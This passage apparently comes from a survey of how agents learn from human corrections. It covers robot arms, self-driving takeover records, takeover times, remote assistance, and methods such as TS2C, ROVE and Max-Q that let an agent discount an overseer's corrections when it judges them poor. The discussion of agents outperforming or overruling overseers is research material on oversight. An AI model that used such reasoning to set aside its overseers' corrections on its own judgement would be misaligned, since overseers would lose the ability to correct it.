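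Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, proposed that the robot should also estimate whether any of its goals can explain the push. They developed the idea further in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020). Their model assumes that a person chooses an input with probability proportional to

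e^(−β × cost)

where the cost depends on the goal and on the effort of pushing. With a high β, she almost always chooses an input that serves the goal well, while at β = 0 she acts at random. Other methods fix β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues have the robot estimate it together with the goal. If a goal fits her input well, the estimate for that goal is high. If the input looks almost random under every available goal, she probably wants something the robot cannot represent.

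Checking every goal takes too long during a task, so for pushes they use a shortcut. The robot calculates the gentlest push, *u**, that would have changed its features by the same amount as the actual push, *u*. Its confidence is

β = k / (2λ × (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

where *k* is the number of joints and λ is the cost of effort. Take an arm with seven joints, λ = 1 and a push with ‖u‖² = 10. If the overseer presses almost straight down to lower the cup, the gentlest equivalent push might have ‖u*‖² = 9, which gives a β of 3.5. If she twists the cup, a light downward press would have lowered the arm just as much. With ‖u*‖² = 2, β is only 0.44. She has spent a lot of effort for a small change in height, so she was probably trying to do something else.

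The robot converts β into a number *p* between 0 and 1, its estimate of how likely it is that its features explain the push, and uses *p* to scale the update:

w_new = w_old + α × p × [Φ(pushed) − Φ(planned)]

When *p* is close to 0, the robot hardly changes its goal. To relate β to *p*, Bobu and colleagues recorded 12 people correcting a robot arm, then analysed the pushes with different features removed from the robot's list. The same push could then be an example of either kind, one that the remaining features could explain or one that they could not. On average, β was significantly higher for pushes the features could explain (p-value = 0.0017).

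Twelve people then taught the arm four tasks. In two of the tasks, the robot had the feature that people were asked to correct, and in the other two it did not. When the feature was missing, the robot that estimated β ended up closer to the desired behaviour than one that treated every push as reliable (p = 0.001). When the feature was present, there was no significant difference. Participants also reported less unintended learning, but they did not think that the robot understood them better or completed the task better. This is to be expected, since disregarding a push keeps the robot from learning the wrong thing but does not teach it what the person wanted.

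The test can also fail when features are correlated. In an experiment with full demonstrations, people guided the arm to keep a cup of coffee away from their bodies, but the robot had no feature for that distance. Some of their paths also happened to avoid a laptop, and from one of these the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. Other people took a direct path past the laptop, and the robot correctly recognised that it could not explain those paths.

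A robot can also wrongly conclude that it lacks a feature it already has. When people demonstrated how to keep the cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually, but the robot's formula rated lowering it immediately as best. A single demonstration could therefore seem poorly explained even though the robot had the right feature. Data from all 12 people resolved this. Bobu and colleagues expect missing features to become harder to detect as robots use richer sets of goals, because a wrong goal is then more likely to fit any particular push.

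### Asking about what is missing

A robot that detects a missing feature can stop and ask for help. In a method from 2021, the person then teaches only that feature. To teach distance from a laptop, for example, she guides the arm from above the laptop to well away from it. The robot learns the feature from a few such movements, adds it to its list, and then works out how much weight to give it. This is more direct than asking for further corrections, which mix the missing feature with everything else the person cares about.

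The person teaching a robot still has to know what it is missing. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) has the robot name the feature it is unsure about before asking for demonstrations. Its user study compares this explanation with asking without context and with first showing the path the robot would currently take. The features are distance from a person and distance from a laptop. The researchers expected explanations to produce more useful demonstrations. To measure this, they trained a reward function on each participant's demonstrations and scored the paths it selected.

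A person watching the robot's path may see that something is wrong but not which feature is responsible, so an explanation that names the feature could save her much guesswork. However, the explanations insert the feature's name into a fixed template, so the robot must already have a name for it. This suits a robot that knows about laptops but has not learned how much they matter. A robot with no concept of a laptop can report only that it does not understand the push, and the person has to supply the concept.

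## What have takeovers shown in self-driving cars?

In 2019, test drivers took over from one company's self-driving cars tens of thousands of times. Driving has produced by far the largest field record of people correcting machines in real time. Companies and regulators collected most of it to judge safety rather than to train the cars, so it gives some evidence on how often takeovers were needed and how well people performed them.

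A person may have to correct a car in one of three roles. A trained safety driver watches a test car from behind the wheel and takes over when necessary, much like the overseers in the robot experiments. An owner supervising a driver-assistance system has a similar job without the training. The third role is easiest to define by the scale that SAE International, an engineering standards body, uses to grade driving automation from 0 to 5. At level 2, as Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) explain in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, the driver has to monitor the road and be ready to step in at once. At level 3, the third role, the driver may do something else until the car asks for help.

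A remote assistant gives the car information or a new goal from outside it, and the car continues to drive itself.

| Arrangement | Who usually notices the problem | Who drives afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | The driver, or the car if it detects a fault | The driver |
| Owner, level 2 | The owner | The owner |
| Owner, level 3 | The car | The owner |
| Remote assistant | The car | The car |

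### Counting disengagements

California has the best-known public record of takeovers. From 2014 until 2026, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies testing self-driving cars to report their "disengagements" every year. *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, a section of the California Code of Regulations, defined a disengagement as the autonomous mode switching off because the technology had failed, or because safety required the test driver to take immediate control. Companies had to report the cause of each disengagement, the type of road and who had initiated it, as well as the number of miles each car drove in autonomous mode.

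Whether safety required a takeover is a matter of judgement. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for its 2026 regulations also describes the old reporting duty much more broadly than the rule was worded, as covering any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones.

A company's results can vary widely depending on which takeovers it counts. Suppose its cars drive 100,000 miles with 100 takeovers. Ten follow a system failure, another 30 are necessary for safety, and the other 60 are precautionary or routine. The company would report 10,000 miles per takeover if it counted only those that follow a system failure, 2,500 if it also counted those necessary for safety, and 1,000 if it counted all of them.

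| What the company counts | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|
| Every takeover | 100 | 1,000 |
| Failures and takeovers that safety required | 40 | 2,500 |
| System failures only | 10 | 10,000 |

Companies also test on different roads. A company that tests in busy city centres will probably need more takeovers than one that tests on quiet suburban streets, even if its software is better. The Robot Report, a trade publication, notes that companies report the data themselves. The California DMV states in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) that the reports are not designed for comparing companies.

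People have used the rates to judge companies anyway. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group critical of Uber's robotaxi plans, pointed out that Uber's partner Nuro averaged 646 miles per disengagement in 2025, down from 2,044 in 2024. The rate alone does not show whether Nuro's software became less reliable, the company moved to harder roads, or it told its drivers to be more cautious.

The total distance driven is easier to interpret. The table combines the DMV's 2026 figures with figures from its earlier release *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025), The Robot Report's account of the 2023 data, and the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

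| Year to 30 November | Test miles | With a safety driver | Driverless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 9,068,861 | 5,801,069 | 3,267,792 |
| 2024 | 4,498,066 | 3,945,171 | 552,895 |
| 2025 | More than 9 million | At least 4.8 million | 4.192 million |

These figures leave out much of the driving. Companies did not have to report disengagements once they were operating under a deployment permit, which allows them to run a commercial service. According to the State Assembly's paper, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and September 2025. The reports also exclude tests of systems below level 3, so they don't cover owners who take over from level 2 systems.

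On 28 April 2026, California abolished disengagement reports. The DMV concluded that they "did not provide meaningful safety insights", and companies had complained about reporting routine events. Companies must now report a test driver's takeover only if the driver was responding to a system failure, such as a malfunction that stops the car from driving reliably. They must also report crashes, total mileage, sudden braking during tests, and driverless cars that get stuck in traffic lanes.

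The new data should be better for finding faulty equipment. They may be less useful for studying human correction, because a test driver can also take over when the car is working as designed but has made a poor decision. Such takeovers may no longer appear in the public record.

### Would the car have crashed?

To find out whether a takeover was necessary, one has to know what the car would have done without it. Waymo estimated this by simulation, as Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020) describe in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*. They counted every time an operator switched off the automated driving, for any reason, and replayed each case as follows:

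1. The simulator starts with the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover. Using the recorded sensor data, it runs the same version of the software that was driving the car and predicts the car's path for the next few seconds.
2. It checks whether this path overlaps with the recorded path of anyone else on the road.
3. If so, it replaces the other road user's recorded movements with those of a model that can brake or swerve to avoid a collision.
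4. If there is still contact, Waymo estimates how severe it would be from the speed, the angle and what the car hits.

The third step matters because a takeover also changes what other people do. Suppose a car slows for a pedestrian who is not going to cross, and the operator takes over to keep it moving. The driver behind has no reason to brake. If the simulator made the car slow but kept the driver behind it at her recorded speed, it would show a collision that she would almost certainly have avoided.

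The study covered 6.1 million miles with trained operators around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2019, and 65,000 driverless miles from January 2019 to September 2020. It found 47 contacts of any kind, including a pedestrian walking into a stationary car. Of these, 18 happened on the road and 29 were simulated. In two of the 29 cases, a real contact had followed a takeover, but the study instead counted the simulated contact without the takeover, which was somewhat worse.

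| Estimated severity | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| No injury expected | 14 | 16 |
| At least a 10% chance of minor injury, no airbag | 1 | 8 |
| At least a 10% chance of minor injury, with an airbag in either vehicle | 3 | 5 |
| More serious injury | 0 | 0 |

The operators therefore seem to have prevented a considerable share of the more serious contacts. But such takeovers were very rare. Schwall and colleagues found no simulated contact in more than 99.9% of disengagements. This implies the operators switched off the automation more than 29,000 times, or at least once every 210 miles. They prevented a contact, or made one milder, only about once every 210,000 miles.

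The other takeovers were not necessarily mistakes. Only a tiny fraction had anything to do with safety, and an operator may also have good reason to step in before a near miss. A takeover by itself may therefore reveal little about danger. An algorithm like RLIF, which penalises the action before each takeover, would have given the same penalty to a car about to crash as to one whose operator had stepped in for a reason unrelated to safety.

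Nearly all 47 contacts involved a mistake by someone else. In one simulation, the Waymo car stopped in front of a vehicle driving on the wrong side of the road, which then hit it at 29 mph. In reality, the operator had avoided the collision. In four other simulated collisions, which were more informative about the software, the Waymo car slowed to turn right and then turned into the path of a vehicle trying to pass it on the right. The operator had taken over each time.

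The counts depend on Waymo's model of how other people react. The model gives one response to each situation, whereas a real driver might have braked sooner or been looking at a phone. Waymo built the model, ran the simulations and published the results, so the study is not an independent check. It also covers too few miles to estimate the rate of severe crashes, and it describes software from 2019.

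The rarity of necessary takeovers also limits what a short road test can show. California's 2026 rules require 50,000 test miles with a driver before the manufacturer of an ordinary car can get a driverless permit. If necessary takeovers occurred at the rate in Waymo's simulations, almost four out of five tests of that length would include none.

### From takeovers to better software

Kendall and colleagues' small car learned lane following directly from its safety driver's takeovers. Waymo describes a less direct process, in which it simulates each disengagement to look for possible collisions and near misses. If the simulation shows that the car could have driven better, Waymo uses the event to develop and test software changes. It then adds the event to a library of scenarios for testing future versions.

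For example, one of the right-turn takeovers could become a permanent test of whether the car waits for a vehicle passing on its right. Imitating the operator's braking would teach the car what she did, but a simulation can test many solutions, including ones she didn't think of. It can also identify takeovers that made no difference before the car learns from them. The process then depends less on the operator's judgement and more on the simulator's accuracy.

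Waymo argues that experience from one car can improve its whole fleet, while a human driver learns mostly from her own experience. But its paper does not measure how much takeovers improved the driving. The paper acknowledges that testing newer software on the 2019 disengagements could give misleading results, because Waymo had already used those events to improve the software.

### How quickly people take over

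Zhang and colleagues compared 129 studies of takeover time, almost all of them in driving simulators. Takeover time here was the time from a request to take over, or from a critical event on the road, to the moment the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average across 520 reported results was 2.72 seconds, according to Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*. At 45 mph, a car travels about 55 metres in that time.

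Reported takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment where the car counted down from 60 seconds, so drivers had no reason to hurry. Takeover time therefore depends partly on how urgent the situation seems, not only on the driver's ability. An earlier review that Zhang and colleagues discuss found average takeover times of 1.14 seconds when drivers had 3 seconds available and 3.04 seconds when they had 7.

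Drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already experienced a takeover in the experiment, and when the car alerted them with a sound or vibration. They were slower when they had been holding a device or looking at something other than the road. Age had no consistent effect.

The effect of traffic is less clear. Liang and colleagues report an experiment in which young drivers without a distracting task needed 2.58 seconds to take over in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. But *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, associates heavier traffic with shorter times. Results may differ because heavy traffic can make a situation both harder to understand and more urgent.

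Takeovers of real cars may be quicker. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from manufacturers' reports of 1,143 takeovers. Many of these drivers were probably trained testers who were already watching the road, so the average may be a poor guide to how quickly an owner watching a film would take over.

Averages also hide the slowest drivers, who are most at risk. In the heavy-traffic experiment, a young driver whose time was one standard deviation above the average took 4.69 seconds. Martens and Zhang (2020), who worked on the 129-study review, point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that collisions come from the outliers. They add that the review measured how fast people took over, not how well they drove afterwards.

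Sometimes an average driver would be too slow to take over in time. In October 2021, a rounding error caused the automated driving system in a Pony.ai test car to shut down, and the car hit a street sign within 2.5 seconds, which is less than the average takeover time in the simulator studies.

Liang and colleagues conclude that drivers take over better when they have somewhat more time than they need, but worse when the warning comes much too early. A driver who sees no reason for a takeover request may treat it as a false alarm. The researchers recommend predicting how long each driver will need and adding a margin, though no one has yet established how well this works.

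These delays also affect learning from takeovers. If a car makes ten decisions a second and an overseer takes 1.14 to 2.72 seconds to respond, her response comes 11 to 27 decisions after the event that alarmed her. As with TAMER's button presses, the learning algorithm has to allow for the delay.

### When there is almost nothing to correct

Most takeover studies measure how people respond to an event in a fairly short session, but safety drivers may have to watch for much longer. At an average speed of 25 mph, Waymo's 210,000 miles per necessary takeover corresponds to 8,400 hours, so an operator could work full-time for about four years without preventing a contact.

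People are not good at watching for rare events. In experiments in the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock-like dial for rare double jumps of its pointer. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. A safety driver's attention can decline in the same way, and a reliable car also gives her reason to expect that nothing will happen.

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's system had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. The safety driver had been looking at her phone. Investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

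The Board gave the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. Uber had relied on her to catch the system's mistakes, and the Board also blamed the company for inadequately assessing safety risks, poorly overseeing its drivers and lacking effective measures against complacency.

The crash also shows how a method like Sirius, which treats a lack of takeovers as a sign of trust, could learn from inattention as if it were trust. The Tempe driver left the car alone for almost all of those 5.6 seconds because she had not seen the danger. Telling the two apart would require information about where she was looking, as well as a record of her takeovers.

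Waymo says it selects operators with good driving records, trains them in defensive driving and teaches them about fatigue. It restricts their phone use and continually monitors them for drowsiness. California's 2026 regulations require test drivers to monitor the road, the car's movements and the automated system, and to be ready to take over immediately. These measures address the causes of the Tempe crash, but they cannot relieve the monotony of waiting four years for a necessary takeover.

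### Advice from a distance

With remote assistance, no one has to watch every car continuously, because a car can request help when it cannot handle a situation. California distinguishes a remote assistant from a remote driver, who performs some or all of the driving in real time. The assistant may give the car information, suggest a revised goal or tell it to make a safe stop. For example, she might tell a car facing a blocked street to take another route, but the car would steer and brake by itself.

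This makes remote assistance less vulnerable to slow human reactions, but the car has to detect that it needs help, and one that is confidently making a mistake may never request it. Remote assistance works best when cars get into difficulty at different times. If each of 1,000 cars independently needs help for one minute in every 1,000, an average of one assistant would be busy at any time, but a problem that affects every car could produce 1,000 requests at once.

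On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars stopped for at least two minutes on 1,593 occasions, according to the State Assembly's paper. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and were kept on hold for 53 minutes during one call. Waymo has since updated its software to handle unpowered traffic lights. The Assembly's figures do not show how many cars sent requests for help to an assistant, or how often the assistants' advice was wrong.

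Since 1 July 2026, California has required companies to answer emergency responders' calls within 30 seconds. Remote assistants must hold a valid driving licence, which can be from another country, and be able to bring a car to a controlled stop. The California DMV's *Adopted Regulatory Text* applies the requirements for remote staff to commercial services as well as tests.

Companies must also report when a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and someone has to retrieve or drive it. The report includes how long the car was stuck, what the company tried before a person took control, and whether any of the company's other cars were stuck at the same time. Companies do not have to report a stop under this requirement if a remote assistant's advice gets the car moving again, so the new records will include many of the cases in which remote advice failed but cannot be used to calculate how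 often it succeeded.

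## Does correction stay informative when the agent is better than its overseer?

A correction is informative if it is likelier after a worse action than after a better one:

P(correction | worse action) > P(correction | better action)

where the bar means "given". As an agent improves, its mistakes become rarer, and the overseer may also stop recognising its good actions.

### When mistakes are rare

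Suppose an overseer objects to 80% of an agent's bad actions and 10% of its good ones. The table shows what happens over 1,000 decisions.

| | Agent errs in 30% of decisions | Agent errs in 1% of decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Bad actions | 300 | 10 |
| Bad actions she corrects | 240 | 8 |
| Good actions she corrects | 70 | 99 |
| Share of corrections that are right | 77% | about 7% |
| Information per decision | 0.35 bits | 0.02 bits |

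As with the brain-signal decoder, the overseer is exactly as accurate in both columns. The last row measures how much her correction or silence reduces uncertainty about whether the action was good. It uses the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability *p*,

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

In the first column she corrects 31% of all decisions, and H(0.31) is 0.89 bits. Knowing which actions were bad would still leave an average uncertainty of 0.3 × H(0.8) + 0.7 × H(0.1), or 0.54 bits, about whether she would object. The difference is 0.35 bits.

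Some of the fall is unavoidable, because feedback on an agent that is nearly always right carries little information. Even a perfect overseer could supply only 0.08 bits per decision in the second column, compared with 0.88 in the first.

Her corrections also remain evidence. For the agent that errs in 1% of decisions, a correction raises the chance that the action was bad from 1% to about 7%, which may be a good reason to check it. The harm comes from treating every correction as right. Suppose that each agent copies every correction, that each justified correction repairs a bad action, and that each mistaken one replaces a good action with a bad one. Over 1,000 decisions, the agent that erred in 30% keeps the 60 mistakes she missed and gains 70 new ones, so its error rate falls to 13%. The agent that erred in 1% keeps 2 mistakes and gains 99, so its error rate rises to about 10%. With this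 overseer, copying helps only an agent that errs in more than about 11% of decisions.

Objecting to fewer good actions would help her more than catching more bad ones. If she caught every bad action, only 9% of her corrections of the better agent would be right. If she still caught 80% of bad actions but objected to 1% of good ones instead of 10%, 45% of her corrections would be right. A capable agent therefore needs an overseer who seldom objects without cause. Some people do hold back, like the Tetris trainers who stopped giving feedback when they thought they could not improve the agent further. Others step in for many reasons, as Waymo's operators did.

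### When the overseer rejects the best action

So far the overseer has been as skilled with the better agent as with the beginner, but her skill may also fail. The delivery robot's three corridors are worth 2, 5 and 8, and the overseer would steer into the middle one herself. Suppose she has never seen anyone use the right corridor and thinks it is worth only 1. With a threshold of 1, the takeover rule that Luo and colleagues used for RLIF's simulated overseers gives the following results.

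| Robot's choice | True value | Her estimate | Comparison | Chance of a takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2 | 2 | 5 is more than 2 + 1 | 0.95 |
| Middle | 5 | 5 | 5 is less than 5 + 1 | 0.05 |
| Right | 8 | 1 | 5 is more than 1 + 1 | 0.95 |

The overseer takes over 19 times as often in the best corridor as in the middle one. RLIF would penalise the robot for almost every trip down the best corridor, so the robot would learn to use the middle one.

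More corrections only make the robot more confident in the wrong answer. Suppose it assumes that the overseer's values are correct and starts with even odds that the right corridor deserves a takeover. One takeover there changes the odds to 19 to 1, and a second to 361 to 1.

The number of bits does not reveal the problem. If the robot chooses equally often between the middle and right corridors, her takeovers carry 0.71 bits per decision about which is better, twice as much as in the earlier example. But she is much more likely to take over when the robot chooses the better corridor, so the definition of an informative correction has to include the direction of this relationship as well as its strength.

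The robot also can't discover the error from her takeovers alone, because an overseer with accurate knowledge would behave exactly the same way if the right corridor really were worth 1. To tell the two situations apart, the robot needs other evidence, such as its arrival times.

### Is judging easier than doing?

The main reason to expect correction to remain useful is that people can often judge a task they cannot do well themselves. RLIF relies on this idea, and Xue, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations*, point out that Usain Bolt's coach need not run faster than Bolt. In this field, for example, Deep TAMER agents outscored their trainers at Bowling.

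But Bolt's coach can time him with a stopwatch. The race is over in ten seconds, the result is public, and everyone agrees on what it means. An overseer watching a robot halfway through a task may have none of these advantages.

One difficulty is that an action's benefit may come only later. Suppose the delivery robot goes to its charger at noon with the battery half full, because otherwise it would run out during the afternoon's deliveries. To the overseer, the robot appears to be abandoning its work. To judge the detour correctly, she would have to predict the afternoon's deliveries and the battery's charge, which is most of the work of planning the route herself.

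The overseer may also be unable to see what the robot is responding to. A robot arm with a force sensor might stop pushing a plug and wiggle it because it has met resistance. On video, the robot looks stuck. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people tend to step in after a period of poor progress, so an overseer may well interrupt a manoeuvre that has to undo some progress before it can succeed.

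When an agent uses an unfamiliar strategy, human corrections become less reliable, even if the overseer can see everything. In Teegavarapu and colleagues' data, the reference program scored the trained robot's actions at least as highly as people's corrections in the same situations. The researchers attributed this mainly to people pursuing a different solution. For example, a person who corrects a left-hand grasp may be interrupting a sound plan because she has another one in mind.

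Judging therefore stays easier than doing the task when the overseer can soon see a result she understands, such as whether a peg is in its hole. Without such a result, she has to work out for herself what the right action would have been, and the same gaps in knowledge that limit her own performance then limit her judgement.

### Evidence from outside robotics

Experiments on people who use AI advice provide some indirect evidence. Participants usually make one decision at a time and do not train the AI, but they can overrule a system that may be better than they are. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes a study that kept the design, participant pool and AI accuracy the same across different tasks, including spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds in photographs.

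| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People who were good at identifying birds also seemed to know when the AI had misidentified one. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews did little better than guessing on their own, and their decisions made the combined result worse than the AI's own. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at deciding when to trust the AI. This fits the review task, where checking an answer means doing the task again and nothing in the review shows whether the check was right.

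The same pattern appears across the 106 experiments in their analysis, published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The analysis measures differences with Hedges' *g*, which divides the gap between two average results by the standard deviation of individual results, so a *g* of −0.5 means the combination did half a standard deviation worse.

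| Comparison | Hedges' *g* |
|---|---|
| Person with AI against person alone | +0.64 |
| Person with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where the person was better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |

A person with the last word therefore tended to improve a weaker AI system's results and worsen a stronger one's. The results varied greatly, and the comparison is across different experiments, so something other than relative skill may explain part of the gap. The average loss came from tasks with a fixed set of options. Tasks that involved creating something averaged a gain of 0.19, which was not significantly different from zero.

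In the 2024 analysis, giving the person the AI's explanations or statements of its confidence made no significant difference.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with almost entirely new studies. Combinations of people and AI again beat people alone, with a *g* of 0.53, but fell short of the better of the two by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison, because most experiments did not test the AI alone. Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled separate parts of a task, and explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, but the researchers present these as hypotheses to test. AI agents selected the studies and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some errors may remain.

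Coding agents come closer to live correction, because a user can stop them in the middle of a task. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask for permission before it runs a command. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of these requests and warns that review can become habitual. It also says that, in its own tests of the product, an automatic mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure.

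The approval rate alone can't show how carefully people review. Suppose 1% of requests are bad. A careful user who rejects 80% of the bad ones and 2.2% of the good ones will approve 97% overall, and about 27% of her rejections will be right. A user who rejects 3% at random will also approve 97%, but only 1% of his rejections will be right.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's models. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Claude Code let it act without asking permission in about 20% of sessions. Blockchain News reports that this share rises above 40% by 750 sessions, and that experienced users interrupt Claude Code in roughly 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for new users.

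Experienced users thus approve fewer individual steps but interrupt somewhat more. This may be because users who no longer receive permission requests have to interrupt to object. Experienced users may also set harder tasks. These figures don't measure how many interruptions were justified, so we can't tell from them whether the corrections became more or less informative.

### Knowing how and knowing what for

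All these comparisons count an agent as better if it gets a higher score, but somebody had to choose the score. Suppose the overseer steers the delivery robot out of the right corridor. If she thinks the corridor is slow, arrival times can prove her wrong. But arrival times are irrelevant if she objects because the corridor runs past a ward where patients are asleep. The corridor was worth 8 only on a score that ignored the patients, and her objection is a reason to change that score.

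Practice alone can teach an agent more than its overseer knows about how to achieve a goal. A driving agent can know more than she does about motors, friction and traffic, and can test many routes she has never tried. But practice against a fixed score does not teach it what the score leaves out. The overseer may remain the authority on that, even if she drives much worse than the agent.

A bell-pressing task shows the difference on a real robot. In *OHP-RL*, Mo, Li and colleagues (2026) rewarded a robot arm when a program recognised from camera images that the arm had succeeded. The operator wanted the arm to press the bell from above, since contact from the side could tip the bell over. When the arm was trained without information about the operator's preferences, it tried to make contact quickly and often moved sideways close to the bell. A policy trained with HIL-SERL took a similar shortcut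 when it pushed the lid straight through its opening.

Most corrections probably mix the two kinds of knowledge. The overseer at the junction has a goal, which is to let the patients sleep, and a factual belief that they sleep beside the right-hand corridor. If the ward has moved, that belief is out of date, but her goal is still the same. Goals can also change, as they did when Cobot's users tired of its jokes.

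The robot receives the same tug on the joystick in every case, so it might learn more from whether the overseer keeps objecting after she has seen the result. An objection about speed should fade once she sees the robot arrive early, while an objection about noise should not. This test is imperfect, since people can hold on to mistaken beliefs about how to reach a goal.

### Letting another judge check the correction

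Several methods let an agent discount poor corrections. Each needs a way to identify them, and the source of that judgement determines where the method can be used.

TS2C (Teacher-Student Shared Control), a method by Xue and colleagues, changes the rule for when a teacher program takes over from a learning agent. In earlier methods of this kind, the teacher took over whenever the learner's action differed enough from its own. Under that rule, if the learner tries to overtake a slow car and a cautious teacher always stays behind it, the teacher will stop every attempt and the learner will never learn that overtaking works.

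The TS2C teacher takes over only if

V_teacher(s) − Q_teacher(s, a_learner) > ε

Here V_teacher is the total reward the teacher expects if it drives from now on, and Q_teacher is the total it expects if the learner takes one action and the teacher then drives. Suppose staying behind the slow car is worth 50, and letting the learner begin to steer out is worth 49.8. With ε = 0.5, the teacher does not step in, although it would have acted differently.

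TS2C also has a safeguard for situations unfamiliar to the teacher. It trains several copies of the value estimate, and the teacher takes over if their estimates differ too much. A strategy can therefore trigger a takeover just because it is unfamiliar. To make this less likely, the researchers added random variation to the teacher's driving while collecting data for the estimates.

The value rule comes with a guarantee for the teacher and learner acting together:

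J_together ≥ J_teacher − (1 − β)ε / (1 − γ)

where *J* is expected total reward and β is the share of their disagreement that falls in situations where the teacher takes over. With β = 0.2, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the pair can do at most 8 points worse than the teacher alone. Nothing in the rule limits how much better they can do.

Xue and colleagues tested TS2C in a driving simulator with good, medium and poor teachers, which they made by saving a program at different stages of its training. The learner performed similarly with all three within 200,000 steps. Two older methods did much worse with the medium and poor teachers. The TS2C learner also outperformed its imperfect teachers on roads it had not trained on.

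No people took part, which matters more than usual because even the poor teacher had value estimates fitted to the rewards its own driving had earned for speed, distance and reaching the destination. These estimates gave it a fairly reliable record of results, even though it drove badly. A human overseer who misjudges the right corridor has no such record, and Xue and colleagues acknowledge that TS2C may not work where rewards are unavailable.

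*ROVE* (2026), from XPENG Robotics and three universities, deals with people who step in for good reason but handle the robot badly. Its robot is a humanoid with dexterous hands. When a supervisor sees that the robot is about to fail, it pauses while an operator in a motion-capture system tries to match its posture and then takes control of its whole body. Even skilled operators hesitated at first or pulled the robot's hands back before making progress.

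ROVE divides each such attempt into the robot's own actions, the operator's adaptation and the recovery. Each step normally gets a reward of −1, success ends the attempt with a reward of 0, and failure gets −500. The end of the adaptation period also gets −500. If the operator then needs 100 steps to finish, the recovery starts with a value of about −100, while the moments before it have values of about −600. The penalty after adaptation keeps the operator's rescue from making the robot's mistake look like a success.

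The value estimate is deliberately optimistic. When an outcome is better than predicted, its squared error gets a weight of τ, and otherwise the weight is 1 − τ. Suppose half the recordings from some situation end with a total of −100 and the other half with −500. An ordinary average would be −300, but with τ = 0.9 the estimate is

0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × (−500) = −140

Actions are then judged against the better recordings. ROVE labels the 30% of action sequences with the highest advantages as good and steers the robot towards such actions, so a hesitant movement is not automatically labelled good because a person made it.

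Over three rounds of practice, the robot's success rate rose from 45% to 80% at erasing a whiteboard (20 trials) and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread in a toaster (30 trials). When trained with HG-DAgger, which copied all the operators' actions, the robot did worse than before it received any corrections and often became hesitant.

However, ROVE applies the 500-point penalty to every takeover, whether or not it was warranted, so a supervisor who stopped an unfamiliar but sound manoeuvre would teach the robot to avoid it. The method also requires a record of whether each attempt succeeded.

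Wang and Wang (2026), in *Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning*, use a simpler rule. For a recorded situation, the robot compares the recorded action, which may be a person's correction, with what its policy would do now. It then imitates whichever has the higher estimated value:

a* = whichever of a_policy and a_recorded has the higher Q

If a correction has a value of 0.6 and the robot's own choice has a value of 0.5, the robot copies the correction. Once the value of its own choice rises to 0.7, it stops copying the correction. The robot doesn't need labels showing which recordings came from a person.

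The values come from the task rewards that followed each recorded action, whether the robot or the operator earned them. A mistake that an operator quickly repaired can therefore look valuable, as with other methods that learn from rescues. The robot may also choose an action it has never tried, and that action's value is a guess.

Wang and Wang report 99% success at inserting a USB plug after 30 minutes, whereas HIL-SERL took about five hours to reach 100%. For all six methods, they report the same success rates on the real plug as on a simulated peg task, to the percentage point, without commenting on the coincidence. They also defer the tests that would show how often the robot preferred its own action to a recorded one. The speed is promising but needs independent confirmation, and the results do not yet show that the robot was discounting the right corrections.

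OHP-RL, the system from the bell experiment, adjusts how strongly each correction counts. When an operator takes over, it stores her action and the one she rejected. The policy then learns to reduce

g(s) × (distance to her action − distance to the rejected action)

where g(s), the gate, is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the situation. In situations where people took over, the system trains the gate towards

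σ(Q(s, a_human) − Q(s, a_robot))

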